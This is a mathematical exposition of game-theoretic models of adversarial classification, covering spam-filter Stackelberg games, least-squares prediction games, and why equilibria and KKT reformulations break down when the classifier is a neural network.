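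Surjectivity can easily fail in this step. The commonly used Gaussian kernel gives every message a feature vector of length 1. The theorem's response $\phi(x_i)+\tau_i w$ usually has some other length, so no message corresponds to it. Even plain word lists violate the condition if each feature records only whether a word is present, because those features can only be 0 or 1, while the response may contain values such as 0.8. The method can still work as an approximation in such cases, but the proof no longer applies.

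A neural network does not fit this scheme, even though its last layer computes a linear score from the features that the earlier layers produce. With $w=(1,2)$, a linear adversary loss and $\rho=10$, the adversary should move a message with features $(3,\,0.1)$ to $(2.9,\,-0.1)$, but no input can produce that point because ReLU features are never negative. If negative values were the only obstacle, the adversary would stop at $(2.9,\,0)$, and its problem would again have the kind of constraint that the theorem was designed to avoid. The features a network can produce usually form a much smaller and more irregular set than the nonnegative vectors. If the feature layer is wider than the input, for example, the inputs cannot fill the feature space, whatever the activation function.

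The cost term is a second obstacle because it measures distance between features, whereas a spammer's effort goes into changing the message. A network's features may change a lot after a small edit and barely change after a complete rewrite.

Training the earlier layers as well would make this worse. The learner could multiply all the features by 10 and divide the last layer's weights by 10, which leaves every score unchanged. But $\|w\|^2$ would fall by a factor of 100, and with a linear adversary loss the predicted drop in score would fall from 0.5 to 0.005. Attacks would appear almost useless even though the classifier had not changed. The theorem therefore needs a feature map that is fixed in advance and in which distance reflects how hard each change is for the adversary to make.

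### The spam experiments

Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on four email collections of 75,000 to 170,000 messages each. They trained every method 20 times, each time on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the 4,000 oldest, then tested it on the later mail in chronological order. They split each collection's later mail into 20 parts, which gave 80 comparisons between any two methods. A method won a comparison if its F-measure, which combines the share of spam it caught with the share of messages it flagged that were spam, was significantly higher.

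The table gives the wins and losses for two versions of the Stackelberg filter, one with an adversary that has a logistic loss and one with an adversary that has the worst-case loss of a zero-sum game. The theorem does not cover the worst-case loss.

| Opponent | Logistic adversary: wins–losses | Worst-case adversary: wins–losses |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 69–6 | 50–8 |
| Logistic regression | 57–5 | 29–0 |
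| Support vector machine for invariances | 30–18 | 10–39 |
| Nash logistic regression | 16–14 | 2–57 |
| Stackelberg, linear adversary | 23–10 | 17–46 |

The logistic version beat the worst-case version in 48 direct comparisons and lost in 9, which supports Brückner and Scheffer's case against the zero-sum assumption. The evidence for giving the learner the first move is much weaker, because the logistic version barely outperformed the Nash method, which assumes simultaneous moves, and most of those 80 comparisons were ties.

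The advantage over ordinary training was slight for the one collection that covered only a few months. It also shrank as the training set grew, while the extra computing time increased.

In another test, Brückner and Scheffer counted the changes the model predicts senders will make. With the lowest penalty on changes, it predicted about 15 added and 18 deleted words per spam message, but fewer than two of each per legitimate message. This pattern is sensible because legitimate senders have little reason to disguise their mail.

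The spammers in these collections wrote their messages years before the filters were tested, presumably with other filters in mind, so they weren't responding to the filters under test. The experiments therefore show that planning for an adversary helps a filter stay accurate for longer, which is useful to a provider. They don't test whether spammers respond as the model predicts, or whether the solver found an equilibrium.

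### Convexity when both players move at once

The Nash method in the table comes from a related game in which neither player sees the other's move. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, give conditions under which that game has exactly one equilibrium. Even for an equilibrium to exist, they require both players' losses to be convex and twice continuously differentiable in the score. Both penalties must be strongly convex, meaning their curvature stays above some positive number, and each player must choose from a compact, convex set.

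The learner's loss has to be convex here, although the Stackelberg theorem does not require convexity. A leader only has to minimise one function, and a continuous function can have a minimum without being convex. By contrast, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves that are best responses to each other, and the standard existence proof requires each player's set of best responses to be convex.

Uniqueness takes more. Brückner and colleagues require the two losses to have the same second derivative at every score. They also require strong enough penalties. With equally weighted messages and the quadratic penalties used above, that condition becomes

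$$\lambda\rho > \sup \tfrac14\big(\ell'(s,y)+a'(s,y)\big)^2,$$

where "sup" denotes the least upper bound over all the scores and labels that can occur. The logistic losses from the spam experiments do have equal second derivatives, and for them it is enough that $\lambda\rho$ is at least 1. If $\rho$ is 10, the learner needs a $\lambda$ of at least 0.1. When changing messages is cheap for the adversary, the learner has to regularise more heavily. The remaining condition concerns messages of unequal importance. Either both players weight them identically, or the cost of changing one message must not depend on changes to the others.

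The proof examines how both players' gradients change as both moves change. If the matrix that describes this is positive definite, there can be only one equilibrium. Brückner and Scheffer had published an earlier version of the theorem in 2009, but Kanzow found a flaw in it. The old proof split the matrix into two parts, showed that each had eigenvalues with positive real parts, and concluded that their sum did too. A small example shows why this fails:

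$$\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\4&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&4\\4&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices on the left have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has eigenvalues 6 and $-2$. Convexity for each player separately does not constrain how the players' moves interact, so the 2012 theorem needs the extra conditions.

### Reaching the global optimum with squared loss

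For one version of the Stackelberg game, researchers have since closed the gap that the general solver left. Bishop, Gerding and Tran-Thanh (2020), in *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data*, study linear regression, where the learner predicts a number rather than a class. One of their examples is an insurer that predicts customers' medical costs. The true cost is $y_i$, but the customer would like the insurer to predict some lower figure $t_i$ and alters the application accordingly. The customer minimises

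$$(w\cdot u_i-t_i)^2+\gamma\,\|u_i-x_i\|^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the honest application, $u_i$ is the altered one, and $\gamma$ is the price of altering it. This is a convex adversary of the kind that Brückner and Scheffer's theorem covers, and squared loss makes its response explicit. With $\beta=\|w\|^2/\gamma$, the prediction after the customer's response is

$$\frac{w\cdot x_i+\beta t_i}{1+\beta}.$$

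This is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the one the customer wants. For $w=(1,2)$, $x_i=(3,1)$, $\gamma=10$ and a target of 0, $\beta$ is 0.5 and the prediction falls from 5 to 3.33. Larger weights give the customer more influence because each unit of dishonesty then changes the prediction more.

The learner chooses $w$ to bring these averages as close as possible to the true $y_i$. It does this by minimizing the total squared error, a ratio of two quadratic functions of $w$ and $\beta$, subject to the quadratic constraint $\|w\|^2=\gamma\beta$. This problem is not convex, but Bishop and colleagues solve it globally by guessing a value $q$ for the smallest possible error and testing whether any $w$ does better. If one does, they lower the guess; otherwise they raise it, halving the remaining interval each time.

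Each test checks whether one quadratic function can be negative where another equals zero. By the S-lemma, under mild conditions, the first function is never negative where the second is zero exactly when adding some multiple of the second makes it non-negative everywhere. Finding that multiple is a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues.

Bishop and colleagues compared their method with the 2011 reformulation on the records of 1,338 insurance customers. Their method had lower error at every value of $\gamma$. The older method, which finds only stationary points, gave erratic results at higher values, so the missing guarantee was a practical problem even for a linear model with 13 features.

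The halving procedure is slow because it typically solves about 30 semidefinite programs. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reduces these to a single program by treating $q$, which enters the matrix condition linearly, as another unknown. A change of coordinates then makes most of the matrix diagonal and leaves a second-order cone program, a simpler type of convex problem. On synthetic data with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the halving method took 7,496 seconds, the single semidefinite program 178, and the cone program 0.37. Wang and colleagues therefore claim a speed-up of more than 20,000 times. The cone program also needs a matrix decomposition that took another 0.41 seconds, and including it brings the speed-up closer to 10,000.

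That decomposition becomes the bottleneck for larger data sets. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, avoid it with the substitution

$$\tilde w=\frac{2w}{\sqrt{\gamma}\,(1+\beta)},\qquad \tilde\beta=\frac{\beta-1}{\beta+1}.$$

The new variables always satisfy $\|\tilde w\|^2+\tilde\beta^2=1$, so they lie on a sphere. In the example above, $\tilde w$ is about $(0.42,\,0.84)$ and $\tilde\beta$ is $-0.33$, and their squares add up to 1. The change of variables also removes the fraction, leaving an ordinary least-squares problem on the sphere. A sphere is not a convex set, but mathematicians understand this problem well, and a condition on one matrix's eigenvalues separates its global minimum from other stationary points. One point on the sphere, $\tilde w=0$ and $\tilde\beta=1$, corresponds to infinitely large weights. The original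 game has no weight penalty to rule these out, so Wang and colleagues (2022) have to assume that an optimal $w$ exists.

The best solvers for this version run in time almost proportional to the number of non-zero entries in the data. With 15,000 examples, 30,000 features and only 0.01% of entries non-zero, the 2022 method took 0.037 seconds and the cone program took 991 seconds, more than 26,000 times as long. On dense data, the 2022 method was 11 to 68 times faster. One of the two solvers that Wang and colleagues tried on the sphere is not guaranteed to reach the global minimum, although the two gave nearly identical errors in their experiments.

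*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) solves the spherical version of this special case with closed-form updates after a single matrix factorisation, and reports much shorter running times on large, sparse data sets. It leaves other losses and "highly nonlinear predictors" to future work.

These methods depend on an explicit formula for the adversary's response and on a learner's problem made up of two quadratic functions. Both come from combining squared loss with a linear predictor, so a faster solver alone would not extend the methods to a neural network. The learner also has to know what each data provider wants. Bishop and colleagues assume a verified training set that records these targets, but acknowledge that in many applications nobody could collect one.

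## What goes wrong when the classifier is a neural network

In both classical games, convexity settles how the follower will respond. With a neural network in place of the linear classifier, the follower may have several best responses, or one that changes abruptly when the leader's move changes slightly. Two ReLUs are enough to cause this. Take a network with a single input $x$ and a single adjustable parameter $b$:

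$$f(x) = -\mathrm{relu}(x-b) - \mathrm{relu}(b-x) = -|x-b|.$$

One ReLU is active to the right of $b$ and the other to the left. Both have an output weight of $-1$, so the score peaks at $b$ and falls by 1 for every unit of distance on either side. A spam filter built this way would give a message a higher spam score the closer it was to a template at $b$.

### When the learner retrains a network

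If the adversary leads, it needs to know which classifier the learner will end up with. *Mining adversarial patterns via regularized loss minimization* (Liu and Chawla, 2010) guarantees a single answer because its learner minimises a convex loss plus a strictly convex penalty. With the two-ReLU network, one training example is enough to remove this guarantee. Suppose the adversary makes the training set contain only the input $x=0$ with a target score of $-1$. With squared error, the learner minimises $(1-|b|)^2$, and both $b=1$ and $b=-1$ fit the example perfectly.

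The two networks agree on the training data but disagree elsewhere. The network with $b=1$ gives a message at $x=1$ a score of 0, the highest possible, while the network with $b=-1$ gives it $-2$. A spammer planning to send that message therefore can't tell which score it will get. The spammer would assume $-2$ under the optimistic convention and 0 under the pessimistic one.

A penalty on large parameters does not make the minimiser unique here. Adding $0.1\,b^2$ moves the two minimisers to about $0.91$ and $-0.91$, but the penalised loss is still exactly equal at both. In the linear game, the same kind of penalty guaranteed uniqueness only because the loss it was added to was convex.

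The adversary can ignore ties between networks that give the same scores, such as two that differ only in the order of their hidden units. A second training example, at $x=1$ with a target of 0, would break the tie over $b$ in favour of $b=1$. But a large network often has more weights than training examples, and then many different functions can fit the data equally well.

In practice, the training procedure breaks the tie. Gradient descent ends at 1 if it starts from a positive $b$ and at $-1$ if it starts from a negative $b$. An adversary that knows how the learner picks its starting point could simulate retraining many times and average the results, much as Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues did for other classifiers. This gives the adversary an estimate of its payoff, but the follower is then a particular training program whose output is not guaranteed to be a best response.

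Replacing the learner's training with its KKT conditions also fails. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vorobeychik formulates training-data poisoning as a bilevel problem and observes that methods for it tend to assume convex learning so that they can make this replacement. For a network, the KKT conditions also hold at points where training has failed. The two-weight network described earlier had a whole region where the slope was zero and the network had learned nothing. A solver that looks for the adversary's best move subject to zero slope can pick such a point, and ordinary retraining might easily undo the damage it then attributes to the adversary.

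### When the adversary responds to a network

Now let the learner lead by choosing $b$. The adversary starts with a message at 0 and moves it to $x$ to minimise

$$f(x) + \tfrac12 x^2 = -|x-b| + \tfrac12 x^2.$$

The adversary has the same linear loss as in Brückner and Scheffer's game, and only the classifier differs. The classifier's score has a peak, so the adversary's objective has a local maximum at $b$ and a local minimum on each side, as long as $b$ lies between $-1$ and $1$.

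The slope of the objective is $x-1$ to the right of $b$ and $x+1$ to the left, so the two valleys have their minima at $x=1$ and $x=-1$. The adversary's total cost is $b-\tfrac12$ at $x=1$ and $-b-\tfrac12$ at $x=-1$, so it prefers $+1$ when $b$ is negative and $-1$ when $b$ is positive. The spammer therefore moves the message further from the template, on whichever side it is already on. When $b=0$, the message starts exactly on the template, and both directions are equally good.

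Raising the cost of changes narrows the gap between the two responses but doesn't close it. If the cost is $5x^2$ instead of $\tfrac12x^2$, the responses are $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, and the adversary still switches between them at $b=0$. As with the hinge loss in the zero-sum game, no quadratic cost can compensate for the score's infinitely sharp bend at its peak. A network with smooth activations has finite curvature, so a high enough cost would make the adversary's problem convex again. For example, replacing $-|x-b|$ with $-\sqrt{(x-b)^2+c^2}$ rounds off the peak and limits the curvature to at most $1/c$. With the original cost of $\tfrac12x^2$, the response is then unique for any $c$ of 1 or more. This approach assumes that changing a message is hard for the adversary, which may be false.

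A linear classifier has none of these problems. If the score is $wx$, the adversary minimises $wx+\tfrac12x^2$, and its only response is $x=-w$, so a small change in $w$ produces an equally small change in the response.

The adversary's loss also has to be convex. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2020) studies agents who gain a fixed amount if the classifier accepts them and nothing otherwise. Suppose a spammer gains 1 from acceptance, minus the distance it moves its message. It will move the message 0.99 to reach a boundary that far away, but won't move it at all if the boundary is 1.01 away. The response jumps even though the classifier is linear, because the gain from acceptance is a step function, which is not convex. The paper's algorithm can still make progress because the classifier is linear. Each agent in the model can move its data by at most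 $\delta$, so all its possible reports lie in a ball of radius $2\delta$ around the one the learner sees. Any classifier with that whole ball on one side of its boundary would have given the agent the same label whichever report it made. For linear classifiers, the parameters that pass this test form regions with flat faces, and the algorithm searches among those regions, but a neural network's weights generally don't form such regions.

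### The learner's cost jumps

To complete the game, the learner needs a cost. Let it be

$$L(b,x) = (b+\tfrac12)^2 + x.$$

This illustrative cost keeps the arithmetic easy. Under it, the learner wants $b$ to be $-\tfrac12$ and wants the adversary to move left. No spam filter has this objective, but a version with an ordinary loss follows.

| $b$ | Adversary's best response | Learner's cost |
|---|---|---|
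| $-0.5$ | $+1$ | 1.00 |
| $-0.01$ | $+1$ | 1.24 |
| 0 | $+1$ or $-1$ | 1.25 or $-0.75$ |
| 0.01 | $-1$ | $-0.74$ |
| 0.5 | $-1$ | 0.00 |

The learner's cost falls by almost 2 between $b=-0.01$ and $b=0.01$. At $b=0$ the cost has no gradient, and no subgradient-like slope can replace it, because the function has a jump there rather than a kink.

The missing gradient at $b=0$ matters even though an algorithm would almost never land exactly there, because the cost jumps when the learner crosses that point. The slope is $2b+1$ everywhere else. Suppose the learner starts at $b=0.5$, where its cost is 0, and repeatedly moves downhill by a tenth of the slope, with the adversary responding perfectly each time. It passes through $0.3$, $0.14$ and $0.012$, by which point its cost has fallen to $-0.74$. The next step takes it to $-0.09$, where the adversary switches sides and the cost rises to 1.17.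 The learner then continues downhill to $b=-0.5$, where its cost is 1, higher than at the start even though every slope it used was correct.

For a linear classifier with the same cost, written with $w$ in place of $b$, the response $x=-w$ turns the learner's objective into $(w+\tfrac12)^2-w = w^2+\tfrac14$. This is a parabola with its minimum at $w=0$, and gradient descent finds that minimum from any starting point.

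*Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) mentions choosing a neural network's weights as a decision that calls for its methods. But its convergence results assume that the attacker has a unique best response to every defence, and that the slope of the attacker's objective leads towards that response from any other point. With the two-ReLU network and $b=-\tfrac12$, the best response is $+1$, but the slope is also zero at $-1$, so an attacker that follows the slope could stay there.

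### No best move for a cautious learner

As in Salas's small example of an indifferent follower, whether the game has an equilibrium depends on the choice between the optimistic and pessimistic conventions. For positive $b$ the learner's cost is $(b+\tfrac12)^2-1$, which falls towards $-0.75$ as $b$ approaches 0. Under the pessimistic convention, the adversary breaks the tie at $b=0$ against the learner, and the cost there is 1.25. For negative $b$ the cost is at least 1. The learner therefore needs a small positive $b$ to get close to $-0.75$, and it can always lower its cost by choosing a smaller one. It has no optimal move, so no Stackelberg equilibrium exists.

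Under the optimistic convention, the adversary breaks the tie in the learner's favour, so $b=0$ attains $-0.75$ and an equilibrium exists. But this equilibrium relies on the spammer choosing the option that is better for the filter, which the spammer has no reason to do.

In practice, the learner could choose $b=0.01$, which gives a cost only 0.01 above the unattainable limit. This is a good choice if the model is exactly right. But suppose the spammer's original message is at 0.02 instead of 0. The adversary's switching point also moves to 0.02, so $b=0.01$ is now on the wrong side of it. The adversary responds with $x=1.02$, and the learner's cost is 1.28. An error of 0.02 in locating one message has raised the learner's cost by about 2. In the linear game, the same error would have changed the response and the cost by only 0.02.

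### First-order conditions describe a different game

Brückner and Scheffer's reformulation failed earlier when the spammer's loss was not convex, because the solver could pick whichever zero-slope response was best for the learner. The same thing happens with the two-ReLU network, even though the adversary's loss is linear. The zero-slope points are $x=1$ and $x=-1$ whenever $b$ is strictly between $-1$ and $1$, so the solver sets $b=-\tfrac12$ and $x=-1$, which gives a predicted cost of $-1$.

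That prediction is wrong. At $b=-\tfrac12$, the adversary's cost is 0 at $x=-1$ and $-1$ at $x=+1$, so it will choose $x=+1$, and the learner's cost will be $+1$.

Checking the curvature would not expose the error, because $x=-1$ is a local minimum with the same curvature as the global one. Telling them apart requires comparing the adversary's cost at the two points. The top of the hump, $x=b$, also satisfies the usual extension of first-order conditions to kinks, because the slopes on its two sides have opposite signs. Including it does not change the result here, because the learner can get no lower than $-0.75$ with it.

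The predicted cost of $-1$ is lower than any cost the learner can achieve against a real best response, under either convention. Such underestimates are typical because the slope is zero at every best response in a smooth, unconstrained problem, so the reformulation keeps all the real best responses and can only add points that are not best responses.

### The same failures with an ordinary loss

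It would be reasonable to suspect that the learner's odd cost is to blame. In the symmetric example, a loss that depended only on the score would not jump, because the two tied responses get the same score of $-1$. This is an accident of symmetry. Doubling the weight on one ReLU, and adding a constant so that the filter flags messages near $b$, gives

$$f(x) = 2 - \mathrm{relu}(x-b) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(b-x).$$

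A positive score means spam, the message is spam, and the learner uses the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-f(x)})$. The adversary minimises $f(x)+\tfrac12x^2$ as before. Its two candidate moves are now $x=1$ and $x=-2$, and it switches from the first to the second when $b$ rises past $-\tfrac12$. At $b=-\tfrac12$, the message scores 0.5 at $x=1$ and is blocked, with a penalty $\tfrac12x^2$ of 0.5, while at $x=-2$ it scores $-1$ and is delivered, with a penalty of 2. The adversary's totals are equal, but the learner's loss is 0.47 at $x=1$ and 1.31 at $x=-2$.

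All three failures reappear. The learner's loss jumps at $b=-\tfrac12$. The loss falls towards 0.47 as $b$ rises towards that point, but a pessimistic learner has a loss of 1.31 at $b=-\tfrac12$ and a higher loss beyond it, so it has no best move. The first-order conditions also hold at $b=0.9$ with $x=1$, where the predicted score is 1.9 and the predicted loss is 0.14. The adversary actually responds with $x=-2$, which gets the message through with a score of $-3.8$ and gives the learner a loss of 3.82.

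This version also shows why simulating an attack is not the same as finding a best response. According to Vorobeychik, the attacker's problem is non-convex for deep networks, and the common approach for continuous inputs is projected gradient descent, a version of gradient descent that stays within the allowed changes. He says such heuristics find high-quality solutions, and they often do, but the learner may need the best response. With $b=-0.25$, an attack that starts from the original message at 0 begins to the right of the hump, so it descends to $x=1$, where the score is 0.75 and the message is still blocked. The best response is to the left of the hump, at $x=-2$, where the score is $-1.5$. In one dimension, restarting the search from several random points would easily find it. But an image has thousands of dimensions, and no number of restarts proves that the search has found the lowest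 score.

A zero-sum game avoids some of these problems. If the learner's cost in the original example is the negative of the adversary's, it equals $\tfrac12+|b|$ after a best response. The response still jumps at $b=0$, but the learner's cost only has a kink there. As in any zero-sum game, the two conventions agree, and $b=0$ is optimal. But replacing the adversary's problem with its first-order conditions is no safer. At $b=-0.9$, the solver can pick $x=-1$ and predict a cost of $-0.4$, when the true cost is $1.4$. In effect, it chooses the attack that is worst for the adversary among those that look like local optima.

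### Mirrlees's counterexample

Economists met this problem long before anyone applied Stackelberg games to neural networks. In the principal–agent problem, an employer offers a contract that ties wages to output, and a worker then decides how hard to work. The employer can't observe the effort, only the output. The standard method, which economists call the first-order approach, replaces the worker's choice with its first-order condition. The economist James Mirrlees constructed an example in which this fails, and Bai, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs*, work through it. The leader minimises

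$$(x-2)^2+(y-1)^2,$$

where the follower chooses $y$ to minimise

$$-x\,e^{-(y+1)^2} - e^{-(y-1)^2}.$$

In this example, $x$ is the leader's move and $y$ is the follower's. The follower's objective has two valleys, near $y=-1$ and $y=1$, and $x$ controls the depth of the left one. The right valley is deeper until $x$ passes 1, when the left becomes deeper and the follower's response jumps to it. The leader wants $x=2$ and $y=1$, but moving $x$ past 1 sends the follower to the left valley. The leader's best move is therefore $x=1$, with $y=0.957$ and a loss of about 1.

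When $x$ passes 1, the right valley is no longer the deepest, but its bottom still satisfies the first-order condition. A solver that uses that condition will follow the valley to about $x=1.99$ and $y=0.895$, with a predicted cost of 0.01. The follower's real response to $x=1.99$ is about $-0.98$, so the leader's real cost is about 3.9. Even a solver started at the true optimum would move away from it because, as Bai and colleagues point out, that optimum is not a stationary point of the reformulated problem.

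The method fails in Mirrlees's example even though all the functions there are smooth, so replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function would not by itself fix the reformulation.

Ye (2010), in *Necessary optimality conditions for multiobjective bilevel programs*, gives an example in which the follower minimises $y^3-3y$ subject to $y\ge x-3$, and the leader minimises $(x-0.5)^2+(y-2)^2$ with $x$ between 0 and 4. The cubic has a local minimum at $y=1$ but decreases without bound as $y$ becomes more negative, so for $x$ below 1 the follower chooses the smallest $y$ allowed, $x-3$. At $x=1$ it is indifferent between $-2$ and $1$. The solution is $x=1$, $y=1$, where the leader's objective value is 1.25. Replacing the follower's problem with its KKT conditions allows $x=0.5$ with $y=1$, for a predicted value of 1. The follower would actually choose $y=-2.5$, which would give the leader a value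 of 20.25.

Requiring the follower's cost to be no higher than its true minimum, $V$, which depends on the leader's move, excludes such false responses without requiring convexity. In the two-ReLU game, $V(b)=-\tfrac12-|b|$. At $b=-\tfrac12$ the minimum is $-1$, but the adversary's cost at the false response $x=-1$ is 0, so the requirement excludes it. However, $V$ has a kink at $b=0$, where the optimistic equilibrium lies, and for a real network evaluating $V$ even once means solving the adversary's problem globally. Ye shows that the usual optimality conditions can fail for this formulation too, and recommends imposing both the minimum-cost requirement and the KKT conditions, which makes the true solution more likely to satisfy the combined conditions.

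### When the reformulation is correct

Dempe and Dutta (2010) show in *Is bilevel programming a special case of a mathematical program* that a bilevel problem and its KKT version allow the same pairs of moves and have the same global solutions under two conditions. The first is that the follower's objective and constraints are convex in the follower's move. The second is Slater's condition, which requires that for every move by the leader, some point strictly satisfies all the follower's inequality constraints.

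Convexity is not enough without Slater's condition, which requires some point to satisfy the constraints strictly. In one of their examples, the follower minimises $x^2y$ subject to $y^2\le 0$, so it must choose $y=0$. The leader minimises $(x-1)^2+y^2$, so it should choose $x=1$. But the KKT conditions hold only at $x=0$, because $y^2$ has zero slope at $y=0$ and can't balance the slope of the follower's objective. The KKT version therefore excludes the right answer, which is a different error from the one it makes for the network, where it admits wrong answers.

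However, solvers for KKT problems typically find a local optimum, and Dempe and Dutta show that it need not be a local optimum of the original game, even when the follower's problem is convex, Slater's condition holds and the response is unique. The problem comes from the multipliers, the extra unknowns that weigh the constraints in the KKT conditions. When several sets of multipliers fit the same pair of moves, a solver may stop at a set with no better point nearby, although there is one near another set. In their example, two multipliers must add up to 1, and the leader can find a nearby improvement only from the even split. To be sure that a solution is a local optimum of the original game, one has to check local optimality for every valid set of multipliers.

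Brückner and Scheffer's special case avoids this difficulty because their adversary has no constraints in feature space and therefore no multipliers. An adversary that alters an image usually has constraints, such as a limited range for each pixel, so both kinds of error are possible with a network.

Dempe and Dutta note that without convexity, the follower's globally optimal response is in general not continuous and can jump, which makes it very difficult to formulate optimality conditions or algorithms. Bai and colleagues partly get around this by using the first-order condition on only one side of the jump. In Mirrlees's example, restricting the search to $x\le1$ and $y\ge0.5$ removes the false options and leaves the true optimum. The same idea works for the two-ReLU game with its original cost. A solver restricted to $b\ge0$ and $x<0$ finds the optimistic equilibrium at $b=0$ and $x=-1$,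 with a cost of $-0.75$.

To justify such a restriction, the leader needs a direction in which the chosen response becomes strictly better for the follower than its rivals. Increasing $b$ from 0 is such a direction in the two-ReLU game, because it lowers the adversary's cost at $x=-1$ and raises it at $x=1$. But this argument starts from a known solution and a known set of rival responses. Someone training a network with millions of weights has neither, and would have to find where the adversary switches responses before using the method.

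Small numerical errors add to the difficulty. At $b=-0.01$ in the two-ReLU game, the adversary's cost is $-0.51$ at its best response and $-0.49$ at the other valley. A solver that accepts any response within 0.02 of the best could return either, but the learner's cost is 1.24 with one and $-0.76$ with the other. *On a Computationally Ill-Behaved Bilevel Problem* (2022) describes a more extreme case, in which the follower has a unique best response, its constraint set is convex and every coefficient is 1. The follower's problem is still non-convex, and allowing even a tiny violation of its constraints can put the computed solution arbitrarily far from the exact one.

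## Whether an equilibrium exists, and how hard it is to find

With a neural network, an equilibrium may still exist even though the adversary's response can change discontinuously and first-order conditions can lead a solver to a wrong answer. If the game is zero-sum and the learner moves first with a network of fixed size, mild conditions guarantee an equilibrium without requiring convexity.

### An existence theorem without convexity

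Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, let the learner choose the weights of a network with a given width and depth, each weight between $-E$ and $E$. The adversary sees the weights and adds a perturbation $\delta$ to each input, with no entry larger than $\varepsilon$. The loss $\ell$ is continuous. The learner then minimises its expected worst-case loss,

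$$\Phi(w)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

Adversarial training, a common defence, has the same objective. It trains a network on inputs perturbed within a set budget to raise the network's loss. An equilibrium network therefore solves the adversarial training problem exactly.

The proof that an equilibrium exists relies on continuity and boundedness. For fixed weights, the loss is continuous in $\delta$ and the allowed perturbations form a closed, bounded set, so a worst perturbation exists for every input. A small change in the weights changes the loss under every perturbation by only a small amount. If no perturbation's loss changes by more than 0.01, the largest of those losses can't change by more than 0.01 either, so the worst-case loss $\Phi$ is continuous. $\Phi$ therefore has a minimum on the closed, bounded box of allowed weights,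 and the weights that attain it are the learner's equilibrium move.

The adversary's response can still jump, as it did in the zero-sum version of the two-ReLU game, where the learner's cost had only a kink.

Without a limit on the weights, an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose a filter with score $wx$ trains on one spam message at $x=1$, and the adversary can move it by 0.1. With the logistic loss, the worst-case loss is $\log(1+e^{-0.9w})$, which keeps falling as $w$ grows, so no best weight exists. If the weight can't exceed 5, the best choice is 5, with a loss of 0.011. The equilibrium then depends on a limit the modeller chose. A penalty on large weights would also guarantee a minimum.

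Gao and colleagues say that the adversary's best response is unique "in the generic case". They assume uniqueness for some further results, but the existence theorem holds without it. The best response can't be unique everywhere in the box, because a network with all its weights at zero gives every input the same score, so every perturbation is a best response.

Their claim that the equilibrium network has the highest possible accuracy under attack is also doubtful. They use a margin loss, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one, and minimising its average can mean misclassifying some inputs to lower the loss further on others. For example, suppose a one-layer classifier's spam score minus its legitimate score is $wx+c$, with $w$ and $c$ between $-1$ and 1. Two thirds of messages are spam at $x=1$, the rest are legitimate at $x=0.2$, and the adversary can move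 each by 0.1. The lowest average loss, $-0.83$, occurs at $w=c=1$, where the classifier calls everything spam. Choosing $w=1$ and $c=-0.6$ classifies every message correctly under every attack, but its average loss is higher, at $-0.3$.

### Why a cautious learner may have no best move

If the spammer's profit differs from the provider's loss, whether an equilibrium exists depends on how the spammer chooses among equally profitable responses. *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2024) sets out the relevant continuity properties for games with continuous costs where the follower, here the spammer, chooses from a closed, bounded set.

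Suppose the learner's weights approach some limit. The adversary's best responses to those weights have a subsequence that converges to some attack, and by continuity that attack is a best response to the limiting weights. An optimistic learner assumes it will face this attack or one that is better for it, so its cost at the limit is no higher than the cost it was approaching. This makes the learner's cost lower semicontinuous, meaning that it can jump down at a single point but not up, and such a function has a minimum on any closed, bounded set. A general-sum game with a neural network therefore has an optimistic equilibrium under the same kind of conditions as before.

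A pessimistic learner has to consider every best response at the limit, including any that the adversary never used on the way there. Its cost can therefore jump up at the limit, as it did at $b=0$ in the two-ReLU game, and then no move attains the lowest cost. Neither kind of jump is possible in a zero-sum game, where all of the adversary's best responses give the learner the same cost.

Smooth cost functions don't prevent these jumps. Bolte and colleagues show that games with polynomial costs and a follower choosing from a bounded box can give an optimistic leader a very wide range of discontinuous cost functions. Making the follower's problem convex isn't enough either. *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization* (Chen, Xu and Zhang, 2023) repeats an older example that works like Salas's. The follower's objective is linear in its own move, and therefore convex, but it is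 constant when the leader plays 0, and the leader's cost jumps there. Brückner and Scheffer's adversary avoids this because its penalty for changing a message is strictly convex.

### Nash equilibria are a different matter

The usual existence theorems for Nash equilibria require each player to choose from a convex set and to have a convex set of best responses. If the learner chooses a list of weights, the box of allowed weights is convex, but the best responses may be two separate points, such as $b=1$ and $b=-1$ in the retraining example. If the learner instead chooses the function the network computes, the usual losses are convex in that function, but the functions a fixed architecture can compute don't form a convex set. For instance, $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(-x)$ each need one hidden unit, while their average, $|x|/2$, needs two.

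Gao and colleagues write in their introduction that for networks with fixed structures "Nash equilibria do not exist". Later they make the weaker claim that such equilibria do not necessarily exist, and illustrate it with a two-by-two payoff table rather than a network.

The two-ReLU network supports the weaker statement. In the zero-sum version, the learner's cost is $|x-b|-\tfrac12x^2$. The learner can bring this cost to zero or below for any fixed $x$ by setting $b=x$, but the adversary can raise it to at least $\tfrac12$ for any fixed $b$. At least one player can therefore always do better by changing its move, so there is no Nash equilibrium, although $b=0$ with $x=1$ is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

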